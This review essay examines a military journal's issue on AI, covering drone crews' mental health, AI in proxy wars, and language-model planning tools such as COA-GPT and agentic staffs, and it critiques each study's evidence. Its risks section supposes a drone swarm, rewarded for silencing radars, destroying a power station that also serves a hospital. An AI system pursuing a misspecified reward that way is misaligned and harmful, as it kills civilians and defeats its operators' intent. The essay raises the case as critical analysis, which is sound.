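Alexander has no data of this kind and says research on the question is sparse. He relies on studies of drone crews, including one by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, who found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between US Air Force drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. The finding is good evidence that distance does not protect people's mental health, but it is poor evidence about autonomy because those crews fire their own missiles. His theory is also more convincing for a sergeant with one robot than for an officer who launches a thousand drones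 and may never learn whom they killed. Still, his recommendations would be worth following even if enmeshment proved rare. He wants chaplains and clinicians to help shape weapons policy, and he calls for more research on psychological harm and more ethics training for everyone who will use the weapons.

### AI in proxy wars

Ejazi and Ahmadyan, of the Iranian Association of West Asian Studies, ask how much AI can help the United States win proxy wars. Their title limits the study to 2020 to 2024. They use offensive realism, the theory that states seek security by gaining as much power as they can. They conclude that AI has reduced human losses and financial costs for the United States and raised its chance of winning.

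That is a causal claim, and their method cannot support it. They collect budget figures, descriptions of six American drones, news reports and other scholars' arguments. They do not compare wars fought with and without AI, or measure who won. All six drones entered service well before 2020, and the article often treats remote control and AI as the same thing. Their main examples have further problems:

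| Example | Date | Problem as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, US software that analyzes drone video, first for the war on Islamic State | Before 2020 and continuing | No figures on whether it helped America's partners win |
| Autonomous drone attack on Khalifa Haftar's forces in Libya | 2020 | The drone was Turkish-made, and the attack was not an American operation |
| Spot, a robot dog that helps clear explosives in Ukraine | 2022 | Clearing mines has little to do with winning by proxy |
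| 33,000 AI strike kits for Ukrainian drones, under a Pentagon contract | 2025 | Outside the period, and still awaiting delivery when they wrote |

They also contradict themselves on civilian deaths. The abstract reports a high rate of civilian casualties, the introduction says AI reduces them, a later passage says drone attacks kill many innocent people, and the conclusion says drones reduce collateral damage. And they attribute the 2025 budget request to Donald Trump, an error that two reviewers and an editor should have caught, since the title of the source they cite names Joe Biden.

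The smaller claim that cheap drones make it easier for a state to join a war is believable, because they let the state arm a partner without sending its own troops. Researchers could test whether AI helps a proxy win by comparing the hit rates and losses of Ukrainian units that received the strike kits early with those of similar units that had to wait.

### Holtz without AI

Holtz's article never mentions AI, although Zweibelson credits Holtz in the editorial with joining new AI abilities to the OODA loop. Holtz, who serves in a Marine fighter squadron, joins Boyd's loop to two other theories. The first is from Colonel John Warden of the US Air Force, who pictured an enemy as five rings, with leaders at the center, then essentials such as electricity, then infrastructure, population and armed forces. He thought attacking all the rings at once would paralyze the enemy, and the American-led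 coalition struck more than 150 targets in the first 24 hours of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. The second is from two Chinese colonels, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, who studied the same war and concluded that a weaker state should compete through finance, law, media and cyberattacks.

Holtz uses Warden's rings to find where a rival is vulnerable, the Chinese colonels' ideas to choose means other than force, and Boyd's loop to keep the campaign ahead of the rival's reactions. Against China's semiconductor supply, for example, the United States would combine export controls, diplomatic pressure on supplier countries and publicity about China's dependence on them. To run such campaigns, Holtz proposes an Interagency Action Committee on China, alongside the National Security Council's Deputies Committee. Its members, officials from the intelligence agencies and six departments, including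 State, Defense and Treasury, would carry out policy together. He does not say who would settle a dispute between, for example, Treasury and Defense, and the committee may act slowly if its members have to resolve such disputes themselves.

AI might help search trade data for weak points in a supply chain, but Holtz's reading of Boyd is a reason to limit expectations of it. Holtz stresses that gathering more information or acting faster does not guarantee success, because so much depends on orientation, as James Johnson had also argued.

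### Which AI risks the issue covers

The contributors mention several dangers. Bolen worries about jamming and about drones that mistake civilians or friendly troops for the enemy. Alexander adds the harm to operators, and he is the only one of these authors to make a risk his main subject. Ejazi and Ahmadyan raise untested systems, unclear liability for wrongful strikes, the spread of AI weapons to nonstate groups, and the possibility that cheap drones make targeted killing more frequent. They also briefly mention fake news and manipulated video, which is the closest any of these authors comes to the editors' question about disinformation. Liikola and Blomvall warn of cyberattacks, manipulated data and AI that commanders can neither understand nor oversee.

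None of the papers discusses systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, a problem AI researchers call misalignment. For example, suppose engineers train Bolen's swarm in simulation and reward it whenever an enemy radar stops transmitting. The swarm might learn that the quickest way to silence the radars is to destroy the power station that supplies both them and a hospital. Better software for telling friend from enemy would not help, because the swarm would have identified every target correctly.

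Alexander comes closest to the subject but sets it aside. In a note, he quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who wrote in 2010 that the autonomous robots then being discussed were closer to a washing machine than to the Terminator. That was a fair description of the weapons of the time, but a machine can pursue the wrong goal without having a mind of its own. Liikola and Blomvall suggest that AI could one day set operational objectives by itself, but they treat this mainly as a change in how armies think about their tools and do not ask what would happen if the objectives were bad.

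## Language models in military planning, 2023 to 2026

Two articles in the Fall 2025 issue deal with planning, one by Gallitelli and one by Liikola and Blomvall. More than two years earlier, Benjamin Jensen had tried out a language model with student planners at Marine Corps University. Jensen is a professor at the university's School of Advanced Warfighting and holds a chair in emerging and disruptive technology, according to his university biography. He is also a colonel in the Army Reserve and directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

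Jensen publishes his AI research outside JAMS, mostly through CSIS and the website War on the Rocks. The contents pages of seven issues between Fall 2019 and Spring 2026, including the AI issue, list no article by him. His work has reached the journal's readers mainly through authors who cite it, including Gallitelli.

### Jensen's work with Scale AI

*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes a pilot project at Jensen's school. Dan Tadross managed defense accounts at Scale AI, which works with the Defense Department. Volunteers from the company built an experimental model called Hermes for an exercise in which students planned how to deter an enemy without fighting. They loaded it with military doctrine (including the enemy's), open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence.

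Students asked Hermes what a joint blockade was, how the enemy used diesel submarines, and how trade, elections and Chinese infrastructure projects affected the region. Hermes answered questions about doctrine very well. However, Jensen and Tadross noted that language models tended to struggle with distances and counting, which matter a great deal to a staff working out when an enemy reserve can reach a ford.

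They concluded that officers must help build such tools, that people must still check the answers, and that a trained user can plan better with a model than without one. Their evidence for the last point is thin, and they called the pilot "only illustrative." They logged the students' questions and talked with the students informally, but they report no comparison with students who planned without Hermes.

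Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, went much further in July 2025. They want to replace the "Napoleonic" staff, whose separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and so on have changed little in 200 years. They think it is too slow to fight China and offer three smaller staffs built around AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision:

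- **Networked:** each section keeps its job but works through its own agent. The intelligence agent might pass likely enemy moves to the artillery agent, which picks targets and checks the ammunition. The system is brittle if the links between agents break.
- **Relational:** rival groups of agents each produce a full plan within seconds, perhaps one for a defense and one for a surprise attack, and the commander chooses. A commander with too little experience may ask them the wrong questions.
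- **Adaptive:** a small staff drafts plans with a planning agent, while other agents keep adjusting the drafts as supplies, readiness and the enemy's movements change.

The adaptive staff scored highest in three scenarios from Chinese doctrine: a blockade, a campaign of long-range strikes, and a landing. Officers helped to develop and stress-test the staff designs in three workshops, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rated them, and the designs were themselves built around language models. The agreement between the three models adds little evidence because they were trained on much of the same text. Jensen and Strohmeyer also state that smaller staffs produced more workable options faster than large ones. To show that, researchers would have to test real staffs of both kinds against the same enemy.

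Jensen and Strohmeyer call for a long series of experiments, with evaluators from outside the Defense Department. The department's AI office funded their report, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which stands to gain if staffs adopt AI agents. Even so, Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* proposes the right test, which is to compare staffs that have agents with staffs that do not in every major American wargame that uses AI.

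Jensen considers education even more important than the software. In *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (The Conversation, 2025), he wrote that officers will have to learn how agents work and how to build them, and should use the classroom as a laboratory.

### How COA-GPT drafts a plan

COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army Research Laboratory, automates the part of the military decision-making process in which a staff drafts courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe how it works:

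1. The staff enters the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every unit on both sides with its exact position. One version also accepts a map image.
2. The software adds a few sentences of doctrine and tells the language model, a version of GPT-4, to give each friendly unit one order. The unit can either move to a point and fight whatever it meets or attack a particular enemy unit.
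3. Within seconds, the model returns a plan with a name, a short explanation and arrows on a map.
4. The commander asks for changes in ordinary English, and the model redrafts the plan.
5. Once the commander approves it, the software plays out the battle several times in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. It then reports a total score and the losses on each side.

In the test, 16 friendly units had to cross a river by its four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. Even without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version with feedback scored 3.4 percent below a human expert, who controlled the units with a mouse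 and keyboard throughout the battle.

COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier systems did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because its units had to follow their first orders until the battle ended, while the others could keep changing theirs.

Much of the tactical thinking also came from the human feedback, which was the same two rounds for every plan. In the first, the human told the model to send both aircraft units against the enemy's aircraft. In the second, the human told it to hold one bridge with only the scout unit and send the other ground forces in two groups toward the enemy artillery. The best results therefore show that the model could follow a competent officer's directions, which is useful but a smaller achievement than devising the plan. The enemy was also easy to plan against, since all its units held fixed positions except one aircraft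 unit on a set patrol.

### Gallitelli and the body count

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an amphibious infantry officer who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, compares COA-GPT's scores with the body count, which the Pentagon under Robert McNamara used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors, and even an honest count would not have measured how determined the Viet Cong were. Gallitelli cites Douglas Kinnard's finding that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was a good measure.

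He argues that COA-GPT's scores also leave out what Clausewitz thought mattered most: uncertain information, the will to fight, and friction, the accumulated mishaps and delays that make simple things difficult in war.

The scoring rules support much of this. A plan gains ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and for each friendly unit that crosses a bridge. It loses ten for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back over a bridge. Two very different battles can therefore receive the same score:

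| Plan | Enemy units destroyed | Friendly units across a bridge | Friendly units lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly assault | 6 | 1 | 4 | 60 + 10 − 40 = 30 |
| Cautious crossing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 + 10 − 0 = 30 |

A commander could still tell the plans apart because the software lists the losses separately. But the total alone gives no reason to prefer one plan over another, even if the battalion must fight again the next day and cannot spare four units.

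The mission was to seize an objective in the far corner of the map, but a plan earns no points for taking it. Gallitelli misses this, the most awkward feature of the scoring. He writes that a plan gains points for seizing key terrain, but the only terrain that earns points is a bridge.

The comparison with Vietnam is weaker in other respects. A simulator counts losses exactly, so nobody can inflate them, although that problem would return if a staff entered real battle reports. More importantly, Goecks and Waytowich did not train the language model on the score or mention it in the instructions, and the software calculates it only after the commander has approved the plan. The score therefore did not steer the model toward plans with more kills, whereas units in Vietnam had an incentive to pursue them. For the same reason, Gallitelli's fear that COA-GPT will produce plans that are perfect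 only for the simulated world does not fit this system very well. It would become a serious concern if the Army trained a model to raise its score, or if staffs began to choose plans by their scores.

His argument about uncertainty is stronger. The model received the exact position of every enemy unit, which no real staff has, and little in the game happened by chance. His historical comparison is less careful. In a table, he marks friction as "absent" from the mathematical models of battle by US Army colonel Trevor Dupuy, but earlier in the article he lists friction and luck among Dupuy's factors.

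Some of his technical evidence also fails. To explain overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases, he gives three prices: $1.00 for 100 grams, $1.50 for 150 and $2.00 for 200. A sound model would divide the weight by 100. He says an overfitted model might instead draw a curve like a parabola through all three points and misprice a product that weighs 120 grams. But the three points lie on a straight line, and no true parabola can pass through all of them. A more complicated curve does show the danger:

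Price = x/100 + 0.00001(x − 100)(x − 150)(x − 200)

Here x is the weight in grams. The added term is zero at 100, 150 and 200 grams, so the formula gets all three known prices right. At 120 grams it gives $1.68, when the sensible answer is $1.20.

Gallitelli also warns that AI can present false information with great confidence, citing Andrea Capaccioni's test of references supplied by chatbots. ChatGPT 3.5 got two of ten right and Google's Bard got four of ten. Both systems were obsolete by the time Gallitelli's article appeared, so the figures don't indicate how often a current model invents sources. A staff could find out by testing its own model on its own doctrine.

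He is not always skeptical enough about AI's benefits, either. He writes that Project Maven let 20 soldiers do targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq War, but the headline of the article he cites attributes the comparison to Palantir, which sells the software. He also endorses Jensen's adaptive staff without mentioning that chatbots picked it as the winner. Anyone who doubts that simulated battles are a good guide to war should surely doubt a language model's opinion of an imaginary staff even more.

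His proposals for a second version of COA-GPT are better than his evidence. He wants the system to give probabilities and ranges of risk with each plan, and to revise its orders during the battle. If it can't revise them, it could include rules prepared in advance, such as one that tells an armored unit to fall back and call for artillery if it loses more than 30 percent of its strength in the first ten minutes. Either change would address the weakness that Goecks and Waytowich thought had caused COA-GPT to lose so many units. He also wants live exercises in which both sides plan with AI, so that the enemy reacts.

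### AI in the planner's chair

Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, propose a larger role for AI. They would fill a third or half of a planning team with a multiagent system, a set of AI programs that work on one problem in separate roles. One program might continually invent enemy plans, from likely to far-fetched. Others might explain one specialist's ideas to another or help the leader choose a planning method. They draw heavily on a 2024 JAMS article by Zweibelson to argue that staffs who plan in fixed steps simplify too much and fail to recognize an attack that fits none of their categories.

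Liikola and Blomvall's main example is Crimea. On February 27, 2014, Russian special forces without insignia seized the Crimean parliament. More than two weeks later, Western media still called them "armed gunmen" and "separatists." Within 19 days of the seizure, Russia had staged a rigged referendum on annexation. Liikola and Blomvall call this a "paradigmatic surprise," one that people cannot make sense of with their existing ideas. They think a multiagent system might have warned of such an operation or helped Ukraine recognize it sooner.

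That is possible, but easy to say in hindsight. A system that generates hundreds of unlikely enemy plans may well include the right one, but the staff must still decide which to prepare for. Liikola and Blomvall also describe these systems as free of institutional biases, although language models are trained on what institutions write, including news reports that called Russian soldiers separatists.

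The paper reports no original experiment. The most relevant study it cites, by Nathan McNeese and colleagues, found that emergency-response teams with an AI member worked more efficiently and understood the situation better than all-human teams. Researchers could run a similar test on military staffs, using an invented attack because current models' training data covers Crimea. They would give staffs with and without AI agents the same reports hour by hour, then record how soon each staff recognized the attack and how many false alarms it raised.

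Liikola and Blomvall's view is closer to Gallitelli's than Zweibelson's editorial suggests, because Gallitelli also wants AI agents to be "active members" of planning teams. They disagree about where new ideas will come from. Gallitelli thinks AI depends on past data and will fail to anticipate an unconventional enemy, so humans must supply the imagination. Liikola and Blomvall think doctrine and habit limit human imagination, and that AI can help people overcome those limits.

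### What planners did with the tools

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes a trial of language models at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College. During the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students had access to a model in four of five planning exercises. Joseph Chapa taught at the college and Sofia Cantu was a recent graduate. Their evidence comes from student surveys and the vendor's data on how often people used the tool.

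Students used the model most during mission analysis, near the start of planning, and their use declined before they reached the steps that COA-GPT automates. Those who kept using it reported better answers, but they may have been the more skilled users. Many others began with enthusiasm but gave up when they could not get useful results. Students also tended to ask one another for help instead of the model, which could be a problem for a team in which half the planners are software.

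Students used the model more outside their own specialties. An artillery officer was much keener to consult it when he had to act as a supply planner. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own fields and often found that the model repeated what they already knew. This is understandable, but it means students relied on the model most when they were least able to notice its mistakes.

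Chapa and Cantu recommend training, prepared prompts and fixed points at which every team must consult the AI. The training seems worthwhile, but their evidence does not justify compulsory use. They did not measure whether the AI improved the plans, and some students who stopped using it may have been right to do so.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame set in the Pacific, one of two exercises at the Army War College in July 2025. One team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but required resources the team did not have. The players noticed after 30 minutes, yet one of them still deferred to it and said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake. Nalin and Tripodi's catalog of approved systems could make this kind of automation bias worse.

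In the other exercise, students had to respond to a Chinese cyberattack. They forgot to consider Taiwan, and Donovan's responses did not mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI's design prevents it from reasoning about unprecedented situations. One exercise with a model released in 2024 cannot establish that, and Taiwan is a poor example of something unprecedented, since people have written about it extensively. But the exercise does count against Liikola and Blomvall's hope that AI will reliably point out what a planning team has overlooked.

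Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but they reasonably conclude from it that agents do not yet justify reorganizing staffs as Jensen and Strohmeyer propose. They also advise planners to think about a problem before consulting the AI. This advice is compatible with Chapa and Cantu's suggestion that planners compare their own analysis with the model's, as long as planners write theirs first. Better tools may not solve the underlying problem. Sookermany and Slensvik (2026) observe in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* that plans still fail to fit together when staffs have more data and work faster.

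### Can a staff put a number on will?

JAMS returned to one of Gallitelli's missing factors in its next issue, *Will to Fight* (2026), but none of the issue's 11 articles has AI in its title. The editors also did not mention AI in their call for the Fall 2026 issue, on joint all-domain operations.

In *From the Editor*, the introduction to the Spring issue, Connable (2026) doubts that anyone will ever build a reliable general model of human will, because researchers have studied it for a century without agreeing on how people behave in war. If he is right, the Army could not fix COA-GPT by adding a score for morale. But Connable, who helped lead five government-funded projects on the subject, thinks staffs can make better estimates than they do now. He compares the task to military intelligence, in which analysts use words like "probable" and commanders act on incomplete information.

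A planning system could treat the enemy's will to fight in the same way. The staff of the battalion attacking the bridge might simulate its plan against an enemy reserve that retreats after losing a tenth of its strength, then against one that fights until it has lost half. If the crossing at the ford succeeds both times, the staff does not need to know exactly how determined the enemy is. If it succeeds only against the less determined reserve, the commander knows that the plan depends on the enemy retreating early.
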